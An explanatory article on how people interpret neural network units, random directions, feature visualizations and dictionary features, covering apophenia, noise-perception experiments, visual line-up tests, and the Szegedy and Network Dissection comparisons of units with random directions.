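# Human pattern-seeking when judging neural network units and visualizations

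## What people examine when they interpret a neural network

Neural network interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs. A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through layers of simple arithmetic. Training automatically adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic (the weights) until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what any one part of the network is for. To find out, researchers usually pick a part, collect images or text connected with it, and describe what the collection has in common. They might conclude that one part detects fur and another detects legal language.

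Such descriptions rest on human judgement, and people readily see a common theme in collections that have none. Interpretability researchers have had reason to worry about this since at least 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues claimed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random combinations of a network's units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. A description that sounds right may depend partly on the part of the network being described, partly on the images or sentences shown, and partly on the person looking at them.

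### Units and the space they span

A unit is one neuron or channel of a network. For every input it gives a number, its activation. (A channel is the image-network version: the same small detector applied at every position in the picture. To get one number per image, a researcher can average over the positions.)

Suppose a layer has only three units, and someone runs four photographs through it. The numbers here are invented.

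| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | A random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Car | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Cat | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Striped shirt | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4.7 |

The three numbers for each photograph place it as a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. The cat photograph is at (3, 4, 0). Real layers have more units and so more dimensions. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions in its final layer. The geometry is the same, though nobody can picture 768 dimensions.

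Each unit is one axis of the space. Unit 2 is the arrow (0, 1, 0), and its activation is how far a point lies along that arrow. This is the dot product of the point and the arrow, which multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For the cat, at (3, 4, 0), this gives 3×0 + 4×1 + 0×0 = 4.

The same calculation works for an arrow that doesn't lie along an axis. The last column of the table uses the arrow (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which mixes all three units, and the cat's value along it is 2 − 4/3 + 0, or about 0.7. A random direction is an arrow like this with randomly chosen weights. It gives every input a number, as a unit does, so a person can rank photographs by that number and try to say what the direction "detects".

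Whether the axes deserve more attention than other directions depends partly on the part of the network. Many networks apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU singles out the axes because it acts on each unit separately. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, mention such unit-by-unit operations as the usual explanation for why any unit is interpretable. A transformer, the design behind current language models, also has a residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its result. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect meaning to line up with the axes of the residual stream.

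### What goes in front of the viewer

The simplest thing to look at is a set of top-activating examples. A researcher runs a whole dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by their value on a unit or direction, and reads the few at the top. In the invented layer, unit 2 puts the car first and the cat second. The great advantage of these examples is that they are real inputs, and the researcher can also look further down the ranking. But people mostly read the top few, and ten sentences from a collection of 200,000 are only 0.005 per cent of it. Real inputs also have many properties at once, so the property that drives the activation appears alongside others that merely tend to accompany it.

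Feature visualization generates an image from scratch instead of selecting one from a dataset. It starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps per image. They argue that optimization helps separate what causes a unit to activate from what only correlates with the cause. However, one run generally produces a single extreme image, which may show just one facet of what the unit responds to. In one of their examples, the image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes, while further images and dataset examples, one of which is a spoon, point to fur texture in general.

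Researchers developed dictionary features because many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, as unit 2 does with cars and cats. Unit 2 is invented but modeled on a real neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. The overlap between directions would cause little interference because only a few features are present in any one input.

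Bricken and colleagues tried designing networks with cleaner units, but came to think this could not work for language models, because training to minimize loss can favor a neuron that responds to more than one situation. Suppose a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the right answer full probability in that case but must split its probability among three answers in the rest, for an average loss of about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two answers, and the average loss drops to 0.69.

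So they left the network alone and decomposed its activations afterwards, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small second network that learns a large set of directions, the dictionary, and rewrites each activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of a few of them:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset. Training penalizes the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. In the three-unit layer, the cat's point is five times the arrow (0.6, 0.8, 0), so a dictionary containing this arrow could describe the cat with one number instead of the two that the units need. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries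 of between 512 and 131,072 features. People interpret a dictionary feature much as they interpret a unit, by looking at the inputs that activate it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether the network is fundamentally composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Where apparent meaning comes from

The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia in 1958, in a work on the onset of schizophrenia. The word now also covers the ordinary tendency to see meaningful patterns where there are none. *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* (2020) treats it as a tendency to report something that is absent, and measures it by how often people do this on tasks with known answers. This definition is useful for interpretability because it makes it possible to measure how often researchers see patterns that aren't there, rather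 than only suspect that they do.

Apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random data, comes from the viewer. A person looking for something ten sentences share can try many properties, such as topic, mood, grammar, length, or a recurring word. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, let any shared property count as a pattern, whether structural (all the sentences are equally long) or lexical (all contain some variant of the same phrase). With so broad a definition, some property will often fit most of the sentences by chance, and the viewer may never notice how many others failed first.

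The data and the network can also make a selection look coherent, and in these cases the pattern the viewer sees is real. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe two ways this happens with text. A dataset may cover only a narrow slice of the language, so the sentences farthest along any direction come from that slice. A network also places similar inputs near one another, which they call local semantic coherence, so the neighbours of any sentence tend to resemble it.

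Suppose the dataset for the invented layer holds several hundred photographs of striped clothing, all close to the shirt at (1, 0, 6). The random arrow in the table happens to lean that way, so its top-activating examples would all show stripes. A viewer who reported "stripes" would be right about the photographs but would be wrong to conclude that the arrow stands for stripes. The arrow was chosen at random, and many other arrows that lean the same way would bring up the same pictures because the striped photographs are clustered together.

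A display method can itself make a picture easier to interpret, and feature visualization is the clearest case. Without constraints, the optimization produces something close to static, full of fine high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. To get pictures people can interpret, researchers may penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep activating the unit when they shift, rotate and rescale it slightly. The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a second model trained on natural images that steers the result toward something photograph-like. Olah and colleagues warn that with such a prior, a viewer may be unable to tell which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which came from the second model. Milder techniques can also add misleading details. The same researchers found that when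 they rewarded a set of images for differing from one another, unrelated details such as eyes could appear.

Legible visualizations can still be accurate. Without constraints, the procedure that generates them mostly finds inputs that never occur in practice, and those explain little about how the network behaves on real photographs. But when a viewer recognizes a dog's face in a visualization, both the unit and the constraints have shaped the image, and the viewer can't tell from the image alone how much each contributed.

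### Three controls

A control is material known to be meaningless that people judge in the same way as the real material. The share of control items they call meaningful is their false-positive rate. A claim that 80 per cent of a network's units are meaningful has much stronger support if that rate is 10 per cent than if it is 75 per cent. The comparison works best when the raters do not know which items are controls. What counts as meaningless depends on which source of apparent meaning researchers want to rule out, and they use three main kinds of control.

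Researchers use random inputs to test whether viewers see patterns in anything. They draw, say, ten random sentences from the dataset and present them in the same format as the ten that most activate a unit. Because the choice doesn't depend on any unit, any pattern that raters report comes from the raters or from the dataset. Ten random questions from a cooking forum, for example, do share a topic, and a rater who says so is correct. Feature visualization has no exact counterpart to this control, because the procedure cannot make an image without some target to optimize.

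Comparing units with random directions tests whether the units are special. The researcher picks random mixtures of a layer's units, collects the top-activating examples or optimizes an image for each one, and mixes the results in with those for real units. The viewer, dataset, display and network stay the same. If the units are easier to interpret, they capture something that random mixtures lack. If there is no difference, it could mean that the layer holds meaning in all directions, or that any direction picks out a group of similar-looking examples, and this control alone can't distinguish the two. Neither explanation implies that the network has learned nothing. Details of the set-up also matter. When units pass through a ReLU and random mixtures do not, the mixtures can have negative activations. Cunningham and colleagues set negative values to zero for their random directions so that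 all the activations they compared were non-negative.

Researchers use untrained networks to test whether learning produced the pattern. They keep the architecture but leave the weights at the random values from which training would have started, then repeat the whole analysis. Klindt and colleagues describe the issue as whether interpretability is a function of the model or of the data. Even an untrained network can show patterns, because its inputs and architecture already have structure. Two photographs of blue sky are alike to begin with, and they will usually still be close together after a pass through random weights. An image network's architecture also combines neighbouring pixels from the outset. So if people find as much meaning in the untrained network as in the trained one, the likely sources are the inputs and the architecture rather than the trained weights. To study dictionary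 features, the researcher also has to train a sparse autoencoder on the untrained network's activations, and the resulting features may reflect regularities in the input text that the autoencoder learned.

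## Experiments in which people found patterns in noise

Psychologists used random material as a control long before researchers tried it on neural networks. In 1967 Loren and Jean Chapman studied the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and a clinician infers symptoms and personality traits from it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Illusory Correlation* (2021), they first asked clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. Then they showed students a series of drawings, each labelled with symptoms that supposedly belonged to the patient who drew it but had been assigned at random.

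The students still reported links, largely the same ones the clinicians had listed. They said that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, and that men who worried about their manliness drew muscular figures with broad shoulders. The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation, a relationship that people perceive between unrelated things. The students' answers probably came from ordinary association. People already connect eyes with watchfulness, so they remember a drawing with odd eyes better when it is labeled "suspicious" than when it has another label.

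The experiment weakens one reason for trusting the clinicians' beliefs, which is that many clinicians independently agreed. The students agreed with them as well, with nothing to go on except common associations with eyes and shoulders. This doesn't prove that the clinicians acquired their beliefs in the same way. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, used the same kind of design for handwriting, pairing samples at random with made-up personality profiles. They proposed illusory correlation as one possible reason people continue to use handwriting to judge personality.

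### A letter that nobody drew

The Chapmans' drawings contained real eyes and shoulders, but Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, used white noise, an image whose pixels are set independently at random, like static on an old television. Observers looked for the letter S in one experiment and for a smile on a face in another. None of the images contained either, but the observers "firmly believed" they had seen them.

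The researchers could also recover the shape that each observer was looking for. *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework* (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. An observer is told that half of the images contain a letter and answers yes or no to each one. Since the images contain only noise, the observer can only compare them with a remembered idea of the letter. Images that happen to match that idea slightly better tend to get a yes. The researchers then check, for each pixel, whether black at that position went with a yes.

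A tiny invented example shows why this works. Suppose each image is a grid of three by three pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and an observer is looking for a capital I, which would fill the middle column. The observer says yes whenever at least two of the three middle pixels are black. The middle column has eight equally likely colourings:

- Four of them have two or three black pixels, so the observer says yes half the time.
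- Across those four colourings, each middle pixel is black in three, or 75 per cent.
- The pixels in the outer columns played no part in the decision, so they are black in 50 per cent of the accepted images.

The average of the accepted images is therefore a gray square with a darker bar down the middle, which is the letter I. In the rejected images the middle pixels are black only 25 per cent of the time, so subtracting one average from the other makes the bar stand out more. Researchers call the result a classification image. If the observer had pressed the keys at random, every pixel would be black about 50 per cent of the time in both averages, and the difference would be nearly blank. Since the images were random, the letter came from the observer's expectation.

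In a realistic image each pixel matters much less. If a letter covers 101 pixels and the observer says yes when most of them are black, each of those pixels is black in only about 54 per cent of the accepted images. With 200 accepted images, chance alone moves a pixel's percentage by three or four points, enough to hide the effect. With 5,000, chance moves it by less than one point, which is why such studies need so many trials. *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation* (Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian, 2004) describes a later version with 20,000 stereograms, in which two observers looked for a large plus sign in relief. In another follow-up, Smith, Gosselin and Schyns (2012) asked five people to look for faces in more than 10,000 noise images each. The participants reported a face in 44 per cent of the images and were shocked to learn that there had never been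 one, according to an account in Discover.

An observer who expects half the images to contain an S may simply guess that the most S-like ones do, which would produce the same classification image as seeing an S in them. The method shows what shape guided the answers, but only what people said afterwards is evidence that they experienced seeing it. This distinction matters less when people judge a neural network unit, because a label that began as a guess looks the same in the results as one that began as a vivid impression.

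### The same noise, seen as faces and as letters

In *Faces in the mist* (2011), Rieth, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 699 students in three experiments. They made 480 noise images by scattering dark blobs of three sizes at random. One group looked for faces in them, another looked for letters, and a third looked for faces in the same images, mirrored and with an oval drawn on top.

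Each student began training with 40 images, half of which had an easily visible face or letter blended in. In the next 40, the faces and letters were harder to see. The last 40 training images and all 480 of the main images were pure noise, but the students didn't know this. The instructions encouraged them to answer yes about half the time.

Across all participants, students reported a face in 32 per cent of the main images, a letter in 36 per cent, and a face in 36 per cent when there was an oval. A few guessed that there were no targets and never reported any, but the vast majority said afterwards they were convinced that some images had contained targets. The faces group and the letters group saw identical images, so their reports differed because of what they expected to see.

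Rieth and colleagues also recorded how often students reported a target in the pure-noise images at each stage. These figures exclude students who missed too many of the easy targets or reported fewer than five targets in the main images, so the bottom row is higher than the percentages above.

| Stage | Faces | Letters | Faces in an oval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, half the images with an easy target | 5% | 7% | 3% |
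| Training, half the images with a harder target | 6% | 10% | 4% |
| Training, noise only | 29% | 32% | 31% |
| Main experiment, noise only | 39% | 38% | 41% |

The same students became roughly four to ten times as likely to report seeing something in noise once the real targets were removed. One reason is probably the instruction to say yes half the time, which they could no longer follow honestly when the share of images with targets fell from half to none. Another is that they no longer had clear examples to compare the noise with. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

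A false-positive rate depends on the task as well as the person. The rate may be much higher when raters see a batch made entirely of control items than when the same items are mixed with real ones. The wording of the question matters too. "What does this unit detect?" implies that the unit detects something, much as the students' instructions implied that about half of the images contained a face.

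The experiment is also relevant to whether agreement between viewers is evidence that a pattern is real. All the students in a group saw the same noise, although some saw it upside down. The researchers compared the share of students who reported a target in each image with how dark each pixel was. The relationship was stronger than in 5,000 simulations where they shuffled the shares among the images, so students tended to report targets in noise with dark patches in similar places. The patches were in the centre for letters, and roughly where the eyes, nose and mouth would be for faces inside an oval. Without the oval, the patches for faces were scattered and formed no obvious face. Rieth and colleagues think that people may have seen faces in many different parts of the image, which would blur together in the average.

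Some of the agreement may come from the noise itself. *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness* raises the possibility that random blobs sometimes do form a face-like pattern, which people with a lower threshold for reporting a face then notice. In that case the resemblance is real, and people are mistaken in concluding that somebody put a face there.

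People also differ in how easily they see things in noise. *You Don't See What I See* measured schizotypy, a group of personality traits that resemble mild features of schizophrenia, and found that some of these traits were associated with more reports of things that weren't there and poorer detection of things that were there. Applying one group of raters' false-positive rate to another group is therefore risky.

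### Hiding the real plot among random ones

Statisticians face a similar problem when they think they see a trend in a graph. Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010), in *Graphical inference for infovis*, call this error apophenia, Conrad's term.

*Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposes two ways to control for people's tendency to see patterns in noise. In the first, named the Rorschach after the inkblot test, a viewer looks at plots of random data and describes anything interesting. Every discovery is false, so the share of plots that prompt one is the viewer's false-positive rate, and the descriptions show which false patterns that viewer is most likely to see. The viewer shouldn't know that all the plots are random, because people who know that stop looking. Buja and colleagues suggest that a program could include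 the plot of the real data with some known probability, so that even the person running the test can't tell whether it has appeared.

Wickham and colleagues generated nine bar charts from a uniform distribution, in which every score is equally likely. The charts supposedly show how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks, and it's easy to see patterns in them. Accuracy on one task peaks at around 70 per cent, for example, and few people score between 20 and 30 per cent on another. People underestimate how uneven a random sample looks. If a chart has ten bars, each will hold 50 people on average, but chance typically moves a bar up or down by about 7. The tallest bar will often be near 60 and the shortest near 40, a difference that looks like a real pattern.

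The second method is the line-up, named after the police procedure. The researcher makes 19 plots of random data, inserts the real plot at a random position among them, and asks someone who has never seen the data to pick the plot that looks most different. How the researcher makes the random data depends on the question. To test whether house prices are related to climate, for example, Buja and colleagues shuffled the prices among the cities. This keeps every price and every climate score but removes any connection between them.

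Suppose that there is no connection. Then the real plot is just one more random plot, and nothing about it can attract or repel the viewer more than the others. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the viewer picks position $i$, whatever the reason. The real plot is at each position with probability 1/20, so the probability of picking it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{20} q_i \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{20}$$

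because the $q_i$ add up to 1. The viewer's habits drop out of the calculation. Someone who always picks the plot with the most clusters will pick the real one 1 time in 20, since each of the 20 plots is equally likely to have the most clusters. It doesn't matter how prone the viewer is to apophenia, or that nobody listed in advance which patterns would count. Choosing the real plot is therefore evidence of a connection at the conventional 0.05 level. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2013), in *Validation of Visual Statistical Inference, Applied to Linear Models*, compared line-ups with the usual numerical tests and found that they performed about as well.

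Failing to pick the real plot is much weaker evidence than picking it. Buja and colleagues made line-ups from the daily returns of the bank HSBC, with seven shuffled versions beside the real one. In the line-up for 2005, a calm year, the real series is practically indistinguishable from the shuffled ones. In the line-up for 1998 to 2005, it stands out because of its bursts of volatility. The 2005 series came from the same share but didn't contain enough of the pattern to see.

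For several viewers, Buja and colleagues suggest counting how many of the $K$ viewers choose the real plot, then using a binomial distribution with a success rate of 1/20 to find the probability that at least that many would do so by luck. (They print the inequality the other way round, but their result for a unanimous group, $0.05^K$, fits this version.) If two out of five viewers choose the real plot, the probability is about 0.023. If all five do, it is about 0.0000003.

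The binomial formula assumes that viewers choose independently, and the noise experiments give a reason to doubt that. If five viewers with identical tastes look at the same 20 plots, they will all choose the same one. If the real data are random, the chance that they choose the real plot is still 1/20, the same as for one viewer. Giving each viewer 19 new random plots helps a little, because all five then choose the real plot only if it looks more striking than all 95 random ones, which happens by luck 1 time in 96. Real viewers fall somewhere between identical and independent, so five people who agree about a plot provide more evidence than one person, but possibly far less than the binomial formula implies. The same is true of five people who agree about what a unit detects.

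A line-up for a unit could place its ten top-activating sentences among 19 sets of ten random sentences. This would account for viewers seeing themes in random sentences, as the annotators did in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. But a random direction could pass the same test, so showing that the unit is special would require using the top-activating examples of 19 random directions as decoys. A researcher who ran line-ups for 100 units should expect about five successes by chance even if none of the units differed from the decoys.

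A viewer can also pass a line-up without being able to explain the choice. Buja and colleagues count this as an advantage, but expect most viewers to be eager to name a feature that justifies their choice. The 1/20 chance of a lucky pick applies only to the choice. If a viewer correctly picks out a unit's sentences and says that they are all about law, the line-up is evidence that the sentences differ from the decoys, but it doesn't test whether law is the difference.

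## Random directions compared with individual units in image networks

By 2013 several research groups were interpreting image networks by looking at the images that most activated single units. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this practice assumes the units are special. They compared the top images for units with those for random directions and reported no difference.

### Rows of images from units and from random directions

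Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of activations that a layer produces for an image $x$, and let $I$ be a set of images the network didn't see in training. To inspect unit $i$, the researchers looked for

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

Here $e_i$ is the arrow along the unit's own axis, with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The formula picks the image with the highest activation on unit $i$. To inspect a random direction, they put a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$:

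$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in I} \langle \phi(x), v \rangle$$

Taken literally, each formula gives one image. The researchers also kept images with values close to the maximum, so they had a row of images for each unit or direction.

They first tried this on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, searching its test set. They then repeated it on AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, searching the validation set. These are their captions for the rows, slightly shortened.

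| Network | Units | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Lower round stroke | Upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| | Upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | Lower left loop |
| | Left, upper round stroke | Round top stroke |
| | Diagonal straight stroke | Right, upper round stroke |
| AlexNet | White flowers | White, spread flowers |
| | Postures | White dogs |
| | Round, spiky flowers | Spread shapes |
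| | Round green or yellow objects | Dogs with brown heads |

Without the headings, it would be hard to guess which column came from the units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. This made them doubt that networks sort the different properties of an image into separate units. They compared this to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Directions in the space of word vectors capture relations and analogies between words, but the space can be rotated without losing them, so its individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

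The evidence for the two columns is thin. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the captions themselves, knowing which rows came from units. They used no independent raters and didn't count how many directions gave a coherent row. They state that they chose the paper's examples of images that fool a network strictly at random, but the row captions include no such statement.

Three of the sixteen captions, two for units and one for a random direction, also offer two alternatives, which makes it much easier to find a caption that fits. A viewer with ten simple descriptions of strokes in mind can make 45 more by joining them in pairs with "or", and each pair covers more digits than either description alone. If viewers are this flexible in both cases, units and random directions will look equally meaningful even if the units are better.

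A speaker at a Carnegie Mellon University reading group raised a similar objection in November 2014. The slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, cite a 2009 experiment by Zhu, Rogers and Gibson in which people linked random lists of words with themes such as "related to motel service". The speaker asked how much meaning people would find in an equally large random collection of images. Szegedy and colleagues included no rows of randomly chosen images, so their comparison can't show how much of the coherence came from the viewer. An audience member, Ryan Tibshirani, suggested another possibility, that the units might pick out more prototypical images than random directions do.

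### How a random direction can have a real theme

As with the invented photographs of striped clothing, a row from a random direction can look coherent even if the viewer makes no mistake. A hypothetical layer with only two units shows how often this can happen. The dataset has 60 photographs, 20 each of dogs, flowers and cars. The network has placed each kind in a tight cluster, with the photographs scattered around its centre by about 0.05 in each coordinate. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes both units.

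| Cluster | Centre | Value on unit 1 | Value on unit 2 | Value on the direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Flowers | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cars | (−0.7, −0.7) | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.98 |

The dogs are centred at 0.8 and the flowers at 0.6, a gap four times the scatter. The ten photographs with the highest values will almost certainly all be dogs, so a viewer who captions the row "dogs" will be right about all of them.

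The direction (0.8, 0.6) is typical. Roughly 30 per cent of directions give a top ten of all dogs, 30 per cent all flowers, and 35 per cent all cars. The top ten is mixed only when two clusters nearly tie for first place, which happens for about 5 per cent of directions. Nearly every random direction therefore gives ten images of one kind, as the two units do, and a viewer could not tell them apart.

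A random-image control wouldn't change this. Ten photographs drawn at random from the 60 will all be of the same kind only about 7 times in a million, so the control would correctly show that the viewer didn't invent the theme. But it wouldn't show that the direction stands for dogs, because flowers score 0.6 on it, three-quarters of what dogs score. A later layer that relied on this direction would also respond strongly to flowers. On unit 1, by contrast, dogs score 1 and flowers score 0. The top ten photographs are the same for both, and the rankings differ only further down.

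The example depends on tight clusters. If the scatter were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the top ten for (0.8, 0.6) would be a mixture of dogs and flowers. Coherent rows from random directions are therefore evidence that the layer places similar images close together. This supports Szegedy and colleagues' claim that the space carries meaning, but gives much less support to their claim that the units are no better than other directions.

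### Counting matches to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested whether random directions are as interpretable as individual units, without asking people to caption rows of images. They considered two explanations for why some units are interpretable. The first is that most directions correspond to meaningful concepts, so any direction would be as interpretable as a unit. The second is that such directions are unusual and training aligns them with the units. They treated the first as the default because of Szegedy and colleagues' result.

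They first needed a list of concepts that existed before anyone looked at a unit. They built one, called Broden, by merging several collections of images that people had already labelled. It covers 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat can have the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure for each unit is:

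1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels that carry each label.

The comparison uses a score called intersection over union. If $M$ is the mask and $L$ is the set of pixels labelled with a concept, the score is

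$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

with both counts added up over the images that have labels of the relevant type. The score is 1 if the mask and the concept coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the score is above 0.04, and they keep only the best-scoring concept for each unit. They then count how many different concepts the units in a layer detect. Ten units that all detect dogs add one to this count of unique detectors.

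With a cut-off of 0.04, a unit can count as a detector for a concept even when most of its mask lies outside that concept. Suppose a concept covers 500 of 100,000 pixels and the unit's mask also covers 500. If they share 40 pixels, their union has 960 pixels and the score is 40/960, or about 0.042. The unit passes with 92 per cent of its mask outside the concept. A mask placed at random would share only two or three pixels with the concept, so 40 is far above chance, but the label may still describe only a small part of what strongly activates the unit.

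A low score can also underrate a unit. The map of activations is much coarser than the image, so even a perfect dog unit couldn't trace a dog's outline. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a later version of the method on another network and found a unit that matched airplanes with a score of only 0.09. Its peak activation alone separated airplane photographs from others in a different dataset with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Bau and colleagues also tried several cut-offs in 2017, and although the number of detectors changed, the ranking of the networks by interpretability stayed stable.

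### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues tested conv5, the fifth and last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize types of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The layer has 256 units. They drew a random rotation $Q$ of the 256-dimensional activation space and replaced the activations $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each of the 256 new "units" is a random direction in the old space, at right angles to the others. A typical new unit gives each old unit a weight of around 1/16, positive or negative, and its largest weight is usually only about 0.2.

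Rotation doesn't lose any information, because turning the space back recovers the original activations exactly. If $g$ is the part of the network after conv5, the original network computes $g(f(x))$. A network that receives the rotated activations can apply the reverse rotation $Q^T$ first:

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The two networks produce the same output for every image. If most directions corresponded to interpretable concepts, the units would match different concepts after the rotation, but about as many as before.

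Rotating the axes to random directions reduced the number of unique detectors by 80 per cent. Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes only part of the way, and the count fell further as the rotation grew. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times each for a network trained on scenes and one trained on objects. The count fell in both, and fell more in the scene network, which started with more detectors.

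Because the reverse rotation arguably makes the equivalence trivial, Zhou and colleagues tested whether rotated activations are harder for a network to learn from. They froze the lower layers of a scene network and trained new upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

So the units of this layer match labelled concepts much more often than random directions do, and the network's accuracy doesn't depend on this alignment. Training conditions can also weaken the alignment. Bau and colleagues found that a network trained with batch normalization, a technique that rescales the activations in each layer, had significantly fewer detectors than the standard version, though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 per cent against 50.0). They guessed that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily during training. They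 also found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear in one network after about 10,000 training steps, so these matches depend on what the network has learned as well as on the images.

A fifth of the detectors remain after the 80 per cent reduction. Some random directions match a concept well enough to pass the cut-off, so a researcher who looked at enough of them could fill a figure with convincing examples.

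In 2020, Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network uses its individual units. In a scene network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they switched off the 20 units that mattered most to each type of scene. Accuracy at telling that scene from all the others fell to 53.0 per cent on average, close to guessing. When they kept only those 20 units and switched off the other 492, accuracy dropped by just 3.6 percentage points. The units that mattered to the most types of scene also tended to match labelled concepts best. This is good evidence that the network uses its readable units. They tested only units, however, so the results don't show whether removing 20 well-chosen directions that are not single units would reduce accuracy as much.

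### What people made of the labels

A match to Broden is useful for interpretability only if people agree with the label, so Bau and colleagues used raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to check for agreement. They started with descriptions from an earlier study. Zhou and colleagues explain that three people had looked at the top images for each unit, written a short phrase and said how confident they were. Other raters then judged whether the chosen phrase was valid, and the units that passed became the set of interpretable units.

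For each interpretable unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating areas highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a given phrase described most of those areas. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection. They were shown in random order, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
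|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Both kinds of label did best in conv5, the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated. Units in the early layers mostly respond to colours and textures. Raters found these harder to name consistently, and Broden often lacked a suitable label for them. Even in conv5, raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for objects but only 39 per cent of those for textures.

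The 91 per cent in conv5 covers only units whose descriptions other people had already approved, and excludes the remaining 62 units. The raters also saw no deliberately wrong phrases, so their false-positive rate is unknown. They rejected most of the automatic labels in conv1, so they can't have been accepting everything. But they could easily have accepted a phrase that was only roughly right, because they were asked whether it described "most" of 15 images.

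Several units also had two reasonable labels. People called one conv4 unit a window detector, while its best match in Broden was the texture "chequered". They described another as "horizontal lines", and its automatic label was "crosswalk". The top images fit both labels, and more of them wouldn't necessarily help, because windows are often chequered and crosswalks consist of lines. To tell whether the first unit responds to windows or to the chequered pattern, a researcher would need images of chequered things that aren't windows.

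### Why both results can hold

Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for random directions look as coherent as those for units, while Bau and colleagues found that random directions match far fewer concepts. Both can be true, partly because the two methods examine different amounts of data. Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few highest-ranked images, whereas Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection, whose masks cover the top 0.5 per cent of all positions in tens of thousands of images. This difference mattered when Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit for detecting heads with the best random mixture for the same concept. The mixture's top images looked highly consistent, so a viewer who saw only those images would have had no reason to prefer the unit, but the unit scored higher over the whole dataset.

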